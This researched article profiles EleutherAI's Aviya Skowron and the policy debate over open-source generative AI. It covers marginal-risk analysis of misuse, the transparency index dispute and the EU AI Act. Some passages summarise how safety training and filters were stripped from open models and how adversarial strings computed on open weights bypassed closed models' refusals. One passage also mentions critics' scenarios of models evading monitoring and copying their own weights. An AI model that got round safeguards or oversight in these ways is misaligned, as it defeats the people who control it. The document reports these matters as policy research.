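# Aviya Skowron on the risks and benefits of open-source generative AI

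## Who Aviya Skowron is and which texts carry their views

Aviya Skowron is head of policy and ethics at EleutherAI, a non-profit research institute that trains language models and releases them publicly. Skowron, who uses they/them pronouns, publicly advocates for open-source generative AI, the practice of publishing systems that produce text, images and other content instead of keeping them behind a company's service. They argue that open models serve research, transparency and safety. Critics respond that fraudsters, hackers and people who want to build biological weapons can also use a public model, and that its developer can never take it back. Governments began to consider the question seriously in 2023, when the European Union was negotiating its AI Act and a US executive order required the Commerce Department to weigh the risks and benefits of such models and report to the president.

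In early December 2026, EleutherAI's *Staff* page listed Skowron as the only member of its policy team, which covers data governance, licensing and the institute's dealings with policymakers. According to All Things Open's 2024 conference biography, *Aviya Skowdron* (the title misspells the surname), Skowron advises developers and policymakers, has worked on EU and US regulation, and is a research affiliate of the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory (MINT) Lab at the Australian National University. SXSW's speaker page for a March 2025 panel, *Aviya Skowron*, still lists the MINT affiliation.

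Few people do Skowron's job. On a March 2024 panel at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Skowron explained that open-source developers do not have policy teams and pay little attention to Washington. In the transcript, *Surveying the Future of U.S. Open Foundation Model Policy* (2024), Skowron replies "I'm an anomaly" when the moderator suggests that they are the one exception.

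EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a Discord server. Its founders, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao, wanted to build a public counterpart to GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI offered only through its own service. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, a history by its members, describe the early participants as mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from outside machine learning. They wanted a comparable model open to public study, partly so that its dangers "would not be hidden behind closed doors". The group published the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of training text, and then a series of models that ended in 2022 with GPT-NeoX-20B, at that point the largest English language model open to the public. Volunteers did most of this work in their spare time. Early in 2023 the group became a non-profit institute because, EleutherAI said, most contributors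 could not keep up frontier research on top of a forty-hour week.

The institute now has 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers. As other organisations released large models too, EleutherAI's work moved towards studying how models learn, how to evaluate them and how to build safeguards into open ones. In the mission statement on its website, EleutherAI calls the technology "both highly promising and potentially dangerous" and objects to leaving decisions about it to the staff of a few companies. Skowron is an interested party, since their employer makes the kind of model they defend. However, EleutherAI runs on grants and donations, and it has acknowledged some hazards of openness from early on. Phang and colleagues listed the spread of dual-use research among the drawbacks of working in public, and admitted that the group could not vet open discussion as carefully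 as its major releases.

### Weights, open weights and open source

Much of the dispute depends on exactly what a developer publishes. A language model is mostly a very large set of numbers, called the model weights. During training, a computer adjusts the weights until the model's output fits the training data well. After that, they determine how the model responds to any input. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model and change it without asking permission. The usual way to change it is fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of data.

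The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and gives others access only through its own service or through partners. An outsider can study the model by sending it questions and recording the answers, but the developer can filter those answers, monitor the traffic and retire the model before the study is finished.

An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download. A hospital can run such a model on its own computers, so patient records never leave the building. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), which Skowron co-wrote, counts a model as open if its weights are widely available, even if the developer publishes nothing else and the licence restricts what users may do. Meta's Llama 2 is open by this definition.

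In open-source AI, the developer releases the weights and also shares code, documentation, and the training data, or at least a description of the data, under permissive terms. Outsiders can then check things they can't settle from the weights alone, such as whether the questions in a standard test were already in the training data. If they were, a high score on the test may mean little. EleutherAI's Pythia models were released this way.

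People in the debate do not keep to these terms, and many call any downloadable model "open source". Alan Davidson put the phrase in air quotes at a December 2023 event held by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a Washington advocacy group. He was then head of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that ran the US inquiry. The phrase has a settled meaning in software, where users may run an open-source program for any purpose, study it, modify it and pass it on. Skowron draws on that tradition. At CSIS they said that EleutherAI's models carry no restrictions on use, and called this "freedom zero", the software movement's name for the right to run a program for any purpose.

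The executive order avoided the dispute by using its own term, "dual-use foundation models with widely available model weights". A foundation model is a general-purpose model that others adapt to many tasks, and "dual-use" means it has military as well as civilian applications. Travis Hall, who oversaw the inquiry at NTIA, told the CSIS audience that few models then met the definition, because it covered only the most advanced. The European law instead exempts open-source systems from some of its duties, unless they pose what the Act calls a systemic risk.

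The difference between open-weight and open-source models matters when weighing risks and benefits. CDT's *Launch of NTIA's Public Consultation Process* (2023), a rough transcript of the December event, records Elizabeth Seger of the research centre GovAI saying that many of the risks arise once the weights are released, while the benefits often also require the data, code and documentation. Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher who would soon be first author of the paper with Skowron, agreed with her on the same panel. If they are right, a company that publishes only the weights creates most of the misuse risk critics fear, but provides only part of the research value that advocates promise. Arguments based on EleutherAI's fuller releases do not automatically apply to a model like Llama 2.

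### How firmly each text belongs to Skowron

Skowron has written little on the subject alone. Most texts published under their name also list other people, and some of the texts closest to their work don't name any individuals.

The CSIS transcript is the most reliable source for Skowron's views because it records their answers in full. The panel met on 21 March 2024, six days before NTIA's deadline for public comments, and Skowron sat beside Hall, a State Department official and a former member of the National Security Council staff. Skowron asked for each risk to be analysed separately and said that policy should not concentrate on weights, because much of the harm arises when people use a model.

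Skowron also made an argument about international standing, saying that every delegation at the UK's AI safety summit in November 2023 except those of the United States and Britain had praised open source in its keynote. Skowron worried that American restraint would send a doctoral student who cannot afford a company's fees to a foreign model whose terms of use forbid outputs a Western researcher might need, and said they had read such terms. Steve Lang, the State Department official, replied that he had not had the same impression of the summit, but allowed that it might be a fair reading of how some of the comments came across.

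Skowron gave these short, unscripted answers as EleutherAI's representative, but nobody else wrote or edited the argument. In March 2025, Skowron appeared at the SXSW festival alongside lawyers from Meta and Databricks. The law firm Morrison Foerster's account, *SXSW Retrospective*, reports that Skowron "advocated for more robust transparency and accessibility in AI development", but this is the firm's wording, not Skowron's.

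The next group of texts has a few named authors each. In October 2023, Skowron, Nathan Lambert, SE Gyges and Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director, published *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* on EleutherAI's blog. The Index was a 2023 attempt to score how much AI developers disclose. Because the post has only four authors, each can fairly be held responsible for all of it.

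Skowron's profile on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, also lists them as an author of four research papers: the Pythia paper, the paper with Kapoor, *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training*, and *Beyond Release*, which deals with access to generative AI systems. The Mozilla Foundation's page on Skowron names them as an author of the datasets paper too. That paper was a joint project of Mozilla and EleutherAI from January 2025 that drew on 30 specialists.

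The paper with Kapoor and Bommasani, dated 27 February 2024, is the most substantial of these for the misuse debate, but its views are hard to attribute to any one person. Skowron is nineteenth of 25 authors, in a long alphabetical stretch of the list, so how much they contributed can't be inferred from their position. Their co-authors came from Princeton, Stanford, Meta, GitHub, Hugging Face and the Open Source Initiative, among others. According to a note on the first page, the views are the authors' own and not necessarily those of their employers, so the paper can't be taken as EleutherAI's position either.

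By putting their name to the paper, Skowron committed to its main argument, but because it has multiple authors, it would be rash to assume that Skowron would have written every sentence of it alone. For example, the paper cites the Foundation Model Transparency Index as evidence that developers of major open models tend to be more transparent than their closed counterparts. Four months earlier, Skowron had co-signed the post attacking that Index, whose first author, Rishi Bommasani, is one of the paper's two lead authors. Skowron could think the Index flawed and still accept this finding.

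Statements that EleutherAI issued as a body are the weakest evidence of Skowron's personal views, even though Skowron is responsible for policy there. On 26 July 2023 EleutherAI joined Creative Commons, GitHub, Hugging Face, the dataset group LAION and the think tank Open Future in a position paper on the EU AI Act. Only the six organisations signed the paper, which Creative Commons announced in *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* (2023). They wanted the Act to make clear that building open-source components together and posting them in public repositories does not by itself trigger its requirements. They also wanted it to allow real-world testing during research and to set duties for foundation models that take account of how open projects work.

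An unsigned post on EleutherAI's blog also complained that the Parliament's draft required developers to disclose information about energy use that EleutherAI could not obtain, because cloud providers treat it as proprietary. In 2024 the institute submitted a comment to NTIA's inquiry. Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC* summarises it as a case for giving people close to a model's use more control over it. Skowron very probably contributed to some of this, given their job, but none of it appears under their name.

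### A separate paper on the same subject

Readers could easily mistake another 2024 position paper, on a similar subject, for Skowron's. In *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open Source Generative AI*, Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) rated the openness of each component of 40 language models released between 2019 and 2023. They found that the weights and the code that runs the models were open about as often as closed, but that training data and safety tests were far more often closed. They disputed four common claims: that closed models have inherently stronger safeguards, that their developers can always cut off access, that regulation can make those developers safer, and that the model provider must solve every safety problem. They ended by calling for "responsible" open release, with more disclosure about data, better public tests, security audits, comparisons with closed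 models and studies of wider social effects.

Skowron is not among the paper's 24 authors, none of whom gives EleutherAI as an affiliation. The paper is therefore evidence of the wider debate and of who else makes similar arguments, not of Skowron's own views. A disclaimer says that not every author endorses every viewpoint. The project began at a workshop organised by Meta, which also paid for travel, though the paper states that the company had no editorial input.

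The text also changed between versions. The preprint's abstract says that regulation "is likely to put at risk" open-source generative AI. In *Position* (2024), the version that appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning, the same passage first acknowledges that regulation is important, then says only that it should not endanger the field.

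## How open models serve research, transparency and safety

Besides sending a model questions, a researcher who has its weights can record the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes a sentence, alter some of them and see how the answer changes. Much of interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model arrives at its output, depends on this kind of access. Kapoor and colleagues, including Skowron, call weights essential for several forms of research in interpretability, security and safety.

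A downloaded model also stays the same, so others can repeat an experiment on it long after a company would have retired its own. Researchers can also avoid a company's safety filters. Kapoor and colleagues mention a 2022 study that simulated human behaviour, including toxic speech, which most closed models would have suppressed. Some companies sell limited forms of access. By January 2024, for instance, OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5. But such offers tend to be more expensive and restrictive than open models.

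Some questions also require the training text, such as whether a model exaggerates the prejudices in it.

### Pythia

EleutherAI built its Pythia models to study questions like these. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) presented 16 language models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). They trained one model of each size on the Pile and another on a copy of the Pile with near-duplicate documents removed. All eight models in each set received the same text in the same order. Skowron is one of the paper's 13 authors.

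The team saved 154 checkpoints of each model. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights at one point during training, so the series shows how the model changed as it trained. The first is the untrained model, ten more come from the first 512 training steps, and the other 143 follow every thousand steps. The team also published its code and a tool that reconstructs exactly which text the model received at each step.

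With all this, a researcher can find out whether a model is more likely to memorise a passage that comes late in training. Language models sometimes reproduce training text word for word, which is a problem if the text is private. Several members of the team expected late passages to be memorised more often, because the model had less time to blend them with the rest of its training text. If they were right, a developer could protect sensitive text by placing it early in training.

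To test the idea, the team took the first 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) of every training sequence. They gave the model the first 32 and counted the sequence as memorised if it continued with exactly the next 32. Then they put the results in training order and counted the memorised sequences in each batch of 512. If order makes no difference, and memorised sequences turn up independently at an average rate of λ per batch, the probability of finding n of them in a batch follows the Poisson distribution:

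P(n) = λⁿ e^(−λ) / n!

If the rate of memorization climbed during training, too many batches would have very low or very high counts of memorized passages for a Poisson distribution with a single rate, λ, to fit. In the 12-billion-parameter models the counts fit this distribution extremely well, so order has little effect, and a developer can't prevent a passage from being memorized by moving it. Biderman and colleagues still suggest putting sensitive text first, because the developer is then more likely to notice the problem before training ends.

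Nobody could run this test through a company's service. Outsiders can sometimes extract training text from a closed model, which is how EleutherAI's researchers discovered that AI21 Labs had trained its Jurassic-1 model on the Pile. But they could not tell when in training the model had processed a given passage.

Checkpoints also let researchers test cause and effect directly. The team took four of the models back to the point where 7% of their training remained and reran the rest with masculine pronouns in the text changed to feminine ones. Nothing else changed, so any difference in the finished models came from the pronouns. On WinoBias, which tests whether a model matches occupations with the stereotypical gender, all four gave the stereotyped answer less often, and the largest went from favouring the stereotype to favouring its opposite. A second test also showed less bias, but its scores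 fluctuated so much during training that the team could not tell whether the model or the test was responsible for the fluctuation.

It is unclear how far such results apply to today's much larger models. In the team's third experiment, some models answered questions better when the subject came up often in the training text. This happened mainly in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, and only after about 45% of training. Other effects may likewise appear only at sizes that Pythia doesn't reach.

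### Transparency and its limits

Few open models come with as much material as Pythia, and Kapoor and colleagues attach conditions to the benefits they claim for open models. Access to weights lets auditors, journalists and academics test a model themselves. These testers can include people from marginalised groups, who have often noticed harms that developers missed. But someone still has to do the testing, and weights alone do not show where the data came from, how the developer treated the workers who prepared it or how much energy the training used. They also do not show which industries use the model or whom it has harmed. An open developer may know less about this than a closed one, because people run copies it never sees.

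The other benefits on their list have limits too. When users can modify a model, one company no longer decides for everyone what output is acceptable, but users can also train away the safeguards. Businesses can adapt an open model more freely, but its developer usually doesn't receive the user feedback and conversation logs that closed developers use to improve their products.

Kapoor and colleagues also expect variety to reduce the risk of shared failures. They compare reliance on a few models with the Meltdown and Spectre attacks, which were so serious because many computers used the same families of processor. This benefit is the most speculative, since people who adapt the same two or three open models may still inherit the same flaws.

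### The dispute over the transparency index

Skowron's most detailed criticism of how others measure transparency is the October 2023 post on Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023). The index scored ten developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about the resources behind a model, the model itself, and its distribution and use. The average score was 37. Meta came first with 54 and Hugging Face second, and both had published their weights. The journal version, *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), reported that the gap between open and closed developers was widest on data, labour and computing power, where open developers averaged 53% and closed ones 9%.

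The result favoured open developers, but Lambert, Gyges and colleagues (2023), in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, argued that the index really measured how well a company documents a commercial product. Their main example was BLOOMZ, a multilingual model that the index listed under Hugging Face but that came from BigScience, a large open research collaboration. BLOOMZ lost points because nobody had disclosed how many people it affected or which market sectors used it. Anyone can download the model, so the only way to find out would be to spy on users. It also lost points for information that BigScience had published in its papers. Lambert and colleagues counted more than ten questions that made no sense for a research model.

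OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 48, although OpenAI had refused to publish the model's size, data or training method. Releasing both weights and training data was worth three points. Lambert and colleagues feared "a mostly pay-to-win game" in which large companies hire staff to write something for every question and small research groups fall behind. They valued transparency because it makes other things possible, such as accountability, and they thought a long document about hypothetical harms does little for that. They compared such a document to a gun maker's pamphlets about firearm injuries, which do not make the company more transparent.

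The four declared an interest because they had worked on BLOOMZ or belonged to institutions that had. In the original text, which Lambert (2023) also published in the newsletter Interconnects, they gave BLOOMZ a corrected score of 87%. In the version now on EleutherAI's blog, they lower it to 85% and express regret for overlooking the point awarded for full access to a model. The later version also omits the original's warning that adopting the index as regulation would be a textbook case of regulatory capture.

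The corrected post quotes part of the index team's reply. The team pointed out that developers who release weights can score on six questions, and said it would award points to any developer who states that it does not store or sell user data. Lambert and colleagues answered that GPT-4 had scored on five of the six even though OpenAI had not released its weights. In the journal paper, Bommasani and colleagues list two similar problems among the index's limitations: developers could game the scores, and companies with more legal and documentation staff are likely to do better.

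Later editions addressed some of the complaints. In *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) asked developers to submit their own reports, partly to avoid missing published information in a web search. They kept the same questions, and the average score rose to 58. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) revised the questions substantially, and the average fell to about 41.

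The 2025 results also weaken the claim that open developers are more transparent. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open developers, averaged 30. Meta fell from first in 2023 to last among the six companies scored in all three editions. If Lambert and colleagues are right about the method, missing paperwork explains part of these low scores. Even so, a company can publish a model's weights and keep most other information about it secret.

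### Open training data

In all three editions, training data was among the areas developers disclosed least about. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (Baack, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to copyright lawsuits, which discourage developers from naming their sources. The paper, a collaboration with Mozilla, grew out of a June 2024 meeting. Skowron was one of its four project leads, a more specific role than the author lists of the other papers show.

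Baack and colleagues sort datasets into three tiers. In the lowest tier, the builder documents the sources and processing well enough for someone else to produce a close copy. In the middle tier, anyone can also download the data, and in the top tier, the contents are licensed for anyone to use, change and share. The Pile reaches only the middle tier because, as EleutherAI openly stated, it includes unlicensed text. Much of Pythia's scientific value therefore comes from a dataset with an uncertain legal position.

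They recommend that builders record the source and licence of each document, publish their filtering code with the reasons for every step, and respect signals from website owners who don't want their content collected. They also want people without technical training to be able to check whether a dataset contains their work and ask for its removal. They ask governments for public funding, official certification of works that are out of copyright, and a "safe harbor" that gives builders time to correct licensing mistakes before they face legal consequences.

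Removing documents from a training dataset conflicts with research like Pythia's, because researchers can no longer repeat the training on exactly the same data. Yet older copies of the dataset, with the documents still in them, often stay online. Baack and colleagues acknowledge both problems but don't solve them.

EleutherAI was then assembling the Common Pile, a successor to the Pile containing only public-domain and openly licensed text. It wanted to challenge some leading companies' claim that training a capable model requires copyrighted work, but it could not yet disprove the claim because the dataset was unfinished.

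Many American books published between 1929 and 1964 are out of copyright because their owners never renewed it, but no reliable list of renewals exists, so checking them is slow. EleutherAI used a language model to extract details from the less orderly renewal records, and the model got 3.4% of titles and 2.8% of registration numbers wrong. The team multiplied these rates and estimated that about 380 of 424,059 books would be wrongly classed as free to use. The estimate assumes the two errors are unrelated, but a badly scanned record could easily cause both.

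### Safety and the SXSW panel

Open data can also help outsiders trace harmful behaviour to its source. A 2023 paper on the AI Act by Creative Commons, EleutherAI and four other organisations describes Lensa, an app that turned users' photos into flattering illustrations and sexualised the women in them. Lensa ran on Stable Diffusion, an image model with public weights and a public training dataset. A reporter searched the dataset and found specific images that encouraged this behaviour. With a closed model, the reporter could have shown the bias but not its source. Finding the source did not fix the copies already in use, and the six organisations accept that openness alone is not enough. They also call for safety standards, oversight and clear liability for harm.

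According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Skowron said at SXSW in March 2025 that people often misunderstand safety in open-source AI and reduce it to filtering a model's inputs and outputs. The publisher of an open model usually can't enforce terms of service the way a company can on its own platform. EleutherAI therefore imposes no acceptable-use policy and relies on social pressure among developers to discourage misuse, which can only work on people who care what other developers think.

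The other panellists described different approaches. Ernest Hammond said that Meta attaches use policies and custom licences to some models and may withhold others it considers too risky. Neal Hannan talked about tools that let Databricks' customers monitor the models they run.

Skowron also argued that export controls are futile because AI is fundamentally mathematics, which is available everywhere. This argument is less convincing for large models, because training them also takes expensive hardware. Even for Pythia, EleutherAI relied on computing power from the company Stability AI.

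Skowron called copyright a major blind spot in the debate. They said many developers have stopped talking about training on copyrighted material, and litigation has had a chilling effect on research. They also warned that vague transparency laws could hold back innovation. This warning is consistent with their support for openness, since the 2023 post had already objected to disclosures that require a lot of work from small groups and give researchers little information.

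### The EU AI Act

EleutherAI had made a similar complaint in July 2023 about the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act, which treated OpenAI, non-profit research groups and hobbyists alike. EleutherAI argued that each variant and checkpoint of Pythia would count as a separate model, so the release would need as much documentation, testing and reporting as more than 5,000 commercial products. The Pythia paper covers 16 models with 154 checkpoints each, or 2,464 in total, so the larger figure must include other versions, which EleutherAI did not list. Even 2,464 sets of documents would be far too many for a small non-profit to produce.

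The six organisations made five requests in their joint paper: a clear definition of "AI components", protection for shared components, a role for the open-source community in the work of the new AI Office, room for real-world testing, and proportionate duties for foundation models. EleutherAI also promised to comply with the final law as best it could and to publish what this cost.

The final Act, in force since August 2024, removes much of the burden that EleutherAI feared. Osborne (2025) explains in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* that the rules for general-purpose models cover only those that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. A Pythia checkpoint from the first few training steps can't do this. Developers who use a free and open-source licence are also exempt from writing the technical documentation and preparing information for companies that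 build on the model, and those outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there.

Developers of open models must still adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training data. Both duties took effect in August 2025. A group that already publishes its dataset can write the summary fairly easily, but adopting the copyright policy is harder for a group that trains on a dataset like the Pile.

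Developers lose the exemptions if they charge for the model or if its licence doesn't let people freely use, modify and redistribute it, so a downloadable model with restrictions on use may not qualify. The exclusion for systemic risk applies to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The largest Pythia models needed about 2 × 10²², several hundred times fewer, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per training token (6 × 12 billion × 300 billion).

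Developers can follow a Code of Practice to show that they meet their duties. In the third draft, from March 2025, the drafters dropped the requirement for an acceptable-use policy and let developers answer "none exists", which suits a developer like EleutherAI.

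## How Skowron and co-authors answered the misuse objection

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger, Dreksler and colleagues argued in detail against publishing the weights of very powerful models. They accepted that openness had brought large net benefits so far, and that existing models probably did not pose the most extreme dangers. They worried that the next generation might help people with little training obtain biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. They argued that developers should keep the weights of such models private, at least at first.

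Their main reason is that release can't be undone. When a company finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model, it can fix the model for every user or switch it off. Once the weights are public, the developer can only offer a corrected version and hope that people adopt it. People have good reason to update ordinary software, because an update usually protects whoever installs it. But a safety update to a model often removes a capability, and the people who most wanted that capability will keep the old copy. The developer can't monitor what they do with it on their own computers.

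Users can also remove a published model's safeguards. Stable Diffusion came with a filter for unsafe images that users could disable by deleting one line of code. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but further training can undo this. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), one team removed the safety training from the largest Llama 2 chat model using less than $200 worth of computing power. Another team did the same to a closed model through its developer's fine-tuning service, but a company that runs such a service can inspect the data customers submit and block their access.

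An open model may help attackers bypass a closed model's safeguards. Researchers used the weights of two open models, Llama 2 and Vicuna, to compute strings of characters that make a model obey harmful requests, and the strings also worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude. Seger and colleagues count this as a danger of openness, while Kapoor and colleagues cite the same kind of attack as an example of research that open weights made possible.

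Advocates often reply that openness helps defenders more than attackers, as it has in software, where many volunteers find and repair flaws. Seger and colleagues tentatively concluded that this works for software because its flaws usually have quick, complete fixes, but that nobody understands the inside of a large model well enough to repair it so cleanly. They also estimated that the largest Llama 2 model had cost at least $1.7 million to train, but that anyone could run it on rented hardware for about $4 an hour. An attacker who needs only one flaw in a power grid's software may not have to run it for long.

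At the December 2023 launch of the US consultation, Seger conceded that current models added little to what people could find through Google. In CDT's rough transcript, she says that many opponents of open release worry about what later models might do, and that a lack of observed harm is no reason to be unprepared.

### Asking what an open model adds

Kapoor and colleagues, including Skowron, granted most of these facts two months later. They wrote that release is irreversible, that developers can't easily monitor or moderate use, and that users can train away safeguards. But they did not think this was enough to show that open models make society less safe. A model that explains how a virus spreads adds little if Wikipedia explains it too.

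They therefore proposed to measure marginal risk, the amount by which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models or existing technology such as web search:

marginal risk = risk with the open model − risk in the baseline case

The answer depends on the baseline, and Kapoor and colleagues allow more than one. An analyst might compare open release with not releasing the model at all, or with the developer selling access to it through its own service. For the second comparison, the analyst has to check how well the service's safeguards work, since people get around those too.

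They adapted their six-step method from threat modelling, which security engineers use to work out how someone might attack a system. Suppose the worry is that criminals will use an open model to write scam emails tailored to each victim. The analyst starts by describing the threat, including who the criminals are and what resources they have. The next two steps are to find out how much of this fraud happens already, and how well spam filters, operating systems and the law deal with it.

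In the fourth step, the analyst looks for evidence of added risk. If filters catch scam emails equally well whether or not AI wrote them, making the emails cheaper to write may not matter much. The fifth step is to ask how easily defenders could adapt, perhaps with AI tools of their own. Finally, the analyst states the assumptions and uncertainties, such as how fast models will improve.

### Seven studies of misuse

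Kapoor and colleagues then applied these steps to seven earlier studies, one for each misuse vector (specific way of doing harm) they found in the literature. The vectors were tailored scam emails, cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, scams with cloned voices, sexual images of real people made without their consent, and child sexual abuse material. The team judged six of the studies incomplete. The one on scam emails, for instance, described the threat clearly but did not examine whether open models help criminals get past existing filters.

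The study of child sexual abuse material was the only complete one, and found an increase in risk. Photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of the material on the forums it covered, but most computer-generated material came from Stable Diffusion models. Such images can victimise abused children again, and they make it harder for police to find children in danger now.

Kapoor and colleagues stressed that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed, but it does not show on its own that open models have increased the risk. Several of the researchers whose work they reviewed had never set out to compare open models with anything else. The review took one study per vector, so "six out of seven" is weak evidence about the literature as a whole.

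One of the six was the paper by Seger and colleagues, which the reviewers assessed on its treatment of malware. They found no account of how common malware attacks already were, no evidence that open models had contributed to any, and no clear statement of the assumptions behind the analysis. This criticism is fair but limited, because Seger and colleagues were mainly concerned with models that did not exist yet, and nobody could have supplied incident data for those. The sixth step allows forecasts, but a forecast will rarely satisfy someone who wants evidence of added risk.

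The biological weapons study had the most gaps, with four of the six steps missing. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from early 2024 which found that language models were not significantly better than the internet as a source of the information needed for an attack. At the December launch, Kapoor had said that information alone is not enough, because making a pathogen takes laboratory skills that even talented groups need years to acquire. He wanted defences at the companies that synthesise DNA. Seger and colleagues had quoted a warning from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, that models without safeguards could speed up work on biological weapons. Anthropic thought the effect was probably small in 2023 but might become substantial within two or three years. The two sides therefore disagreed less about the models of the day than about future ones.

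### Two cases with opposite results

Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two cases themselves. The first was automated vulnerability detection, the use of programs to search software for security flaws. Attackers have had such tools for decades. They also have a natural advantage because they need only one flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them. But defenders can run the same tools first, pay outsiders to report flaws, and add layers of protection so that one flaw does not expose the whole system.

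The authors knew of no evidence that attackers had succeeded in using open models for this. They also doubted that closed models were much safer, because a company that monitors its service can't easily tell whether a request to find a flaw in code comes from a criminal or from the programmer who wrote the code. When they gave the same faulty code to ChatGPT and Llama 2, both identified that it could write more data than the available memory could hold. Defenders were also starting to benefit from language models, which Google, for example, was using to explain what suspicious files do.

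In February 2024, they concluded that the marginal risk was low. They said this conclusion depends on defenders keeping better access to the best tools and investing in using them, and on better models not dramatically changing the balance between attack and defence. It also covers only the search for flaws. Kapoor and colleagues said that malware needs its own analysis, and complained that people often lump such threats together as "cybersecurity". Skowron also asked for separate analysis at CSIS a month later.

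The second case was digitally altered sexual images of real people, made without their consent. This problem is also older than open models. People had long used Photoshop for it, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women with simpler technology. But open image models made the problem considerably worse. Users can fine-tune one to depict a particular person and then share the fine-tuned model, so others can make such images without any skill. The developer of a closed model can at least block these requests.

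Defence is also hard. Many of the models run on a laptop or a phone, so nobody can stop them from spreading. Social media companies can remove the images, and hosting sites can remove models tailored to produce them, but people also share both through anonymous or encrypted channels. Even if every future model had perfect safeguards, people could still misuse the ones already released. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable.

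So the method can count against openness, and here it supports the critics' point that a release can't be undone. At the December event, Kapoor also used these images to argue that rules covering only models trained with enormous computing power would miss what he considered the biggest harm so far, because the models responsible are small. Seger agreed, but still wanted such rules for other dangers, like highly persuasive AI or systems that escape human control.

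### What the framework leaves out

Kapoor and colleagues admit that their framework isn't enough to decide whether to release a model. It provides no way to weigh added risk against added benefit, or to count what society loses when a developer keeps a model private. It covers only known kinds of misuse. Using it can show that developers and social media companies need to work together, but doesn't ensure that they will.

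A footnote also excludes "speculative AI takeover scenarios". Seger and colleagues had mentioned models that might evade monitoring, copy their own weights or acquire money and computing power without permission, though they too considered this more speculative. Skowron and co-authors did not answer that part of the critics' case.

### A baseline that rises

Other researchers have since questioned marginal risk itself as a standard. If each of ten successive models raises the yearly chance of some disaster by half a percentage point over the last, every developer can truthfully report a small increase, yet the chance is five points higher after the tenth release. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that small increments could add up until someone releases an unacceptably dangerous technology. It added that stronger defences could keep marginal risk low even as models improve,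 which is also the point of the framework's fifth step.

A participant in *marginal risk is bs*, a LessWrong discussion about AI developers in general, proposed a more extreme example with three developers and an independent probability of 80% for each. If that is each one's chance of causing a disaster, the total risk is 1 − 0.2² = 96% with two developers and 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2% with all three. The third developer's marginal risk is only 3.2 percentage points, although its project would be intolerable on its own.

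*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* partly addresses this problem by recommending that developers say whether they are comparing a new model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. Kapoor and colleagues mention both kinds of baseline in one definition, "closed foundation models or pre-existing technologies". Comparing open models with the web search of 2023 would reveal a gradual rise in their risk, whereas an open model compared with the best closed models may look acceptable just because a company has already released something equally dangerous.

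*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this a "slippery slope" and rejects comparison with every available model, since some already circulate without adequate safeguards. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* warns that if one AI company lowers its precautions, the others may decide that they can safely do the same. But the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that a fixed baseline could hold back a careful developer while less careful ones carry on, and it regards the question as open.

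These objections are mostly about how to choose the baseline, and few critics want to abandon the comparison. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) cites Kapoor and colleagues with approval and recommends marginal risk for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks. It also warns that the right baseline is often unclear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose many authors include Kapoor, Bommasani and Seger, presents marginal risk as one way to assess open-weight models but calls it "complex in practice".

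The shortage of evidence has also persisted. In November 2026, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still recommended comparing open-weight models with closed models and existing tools, and found that most evaluations did not do this systematically.

### Who has to prove what

In March 2024, 21 people, most of them Skowron's co-authors on the paper, sent NTIA a comment (Stanford HAI, 2024). Biderman signed it, but Skowron did not. The signatories wrote that anyone who claims open models pose unique risks must show how those models differ from search engines, Wikipedia, closed models and other sources of the same threat. They wanted substantial evidence before the government imposed substantive requirements on developers. They made an exception for the two kinds of sexual imagery, where they considered the danger significant, but thought it might be better to act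 against the images' distribution than against the model weights.

NTIA reached a similar position later that year. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, the agency found that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor models and act if they became more dangerous.

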